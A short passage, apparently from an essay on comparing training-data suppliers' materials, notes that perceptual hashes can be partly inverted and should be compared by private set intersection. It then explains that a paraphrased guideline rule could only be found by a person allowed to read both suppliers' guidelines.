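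Suppliers have a similar problem if they exchange perceptual hashes to compare altered images. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reports that attackers can partly reconstruct images from all commonly used types of perceptual hash. It recommends treating the hashes as almost as sensitive as the images and comparing them through private set intersection.

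None of these methods would have found the rule about seated people. If the two suppliers had confidentially compared their guidelines sentence by sentence, they would have found no match, because B's supplier had rewritten the rule in its own words. To find it, someone who was allowed to see both guidelines had to read them.
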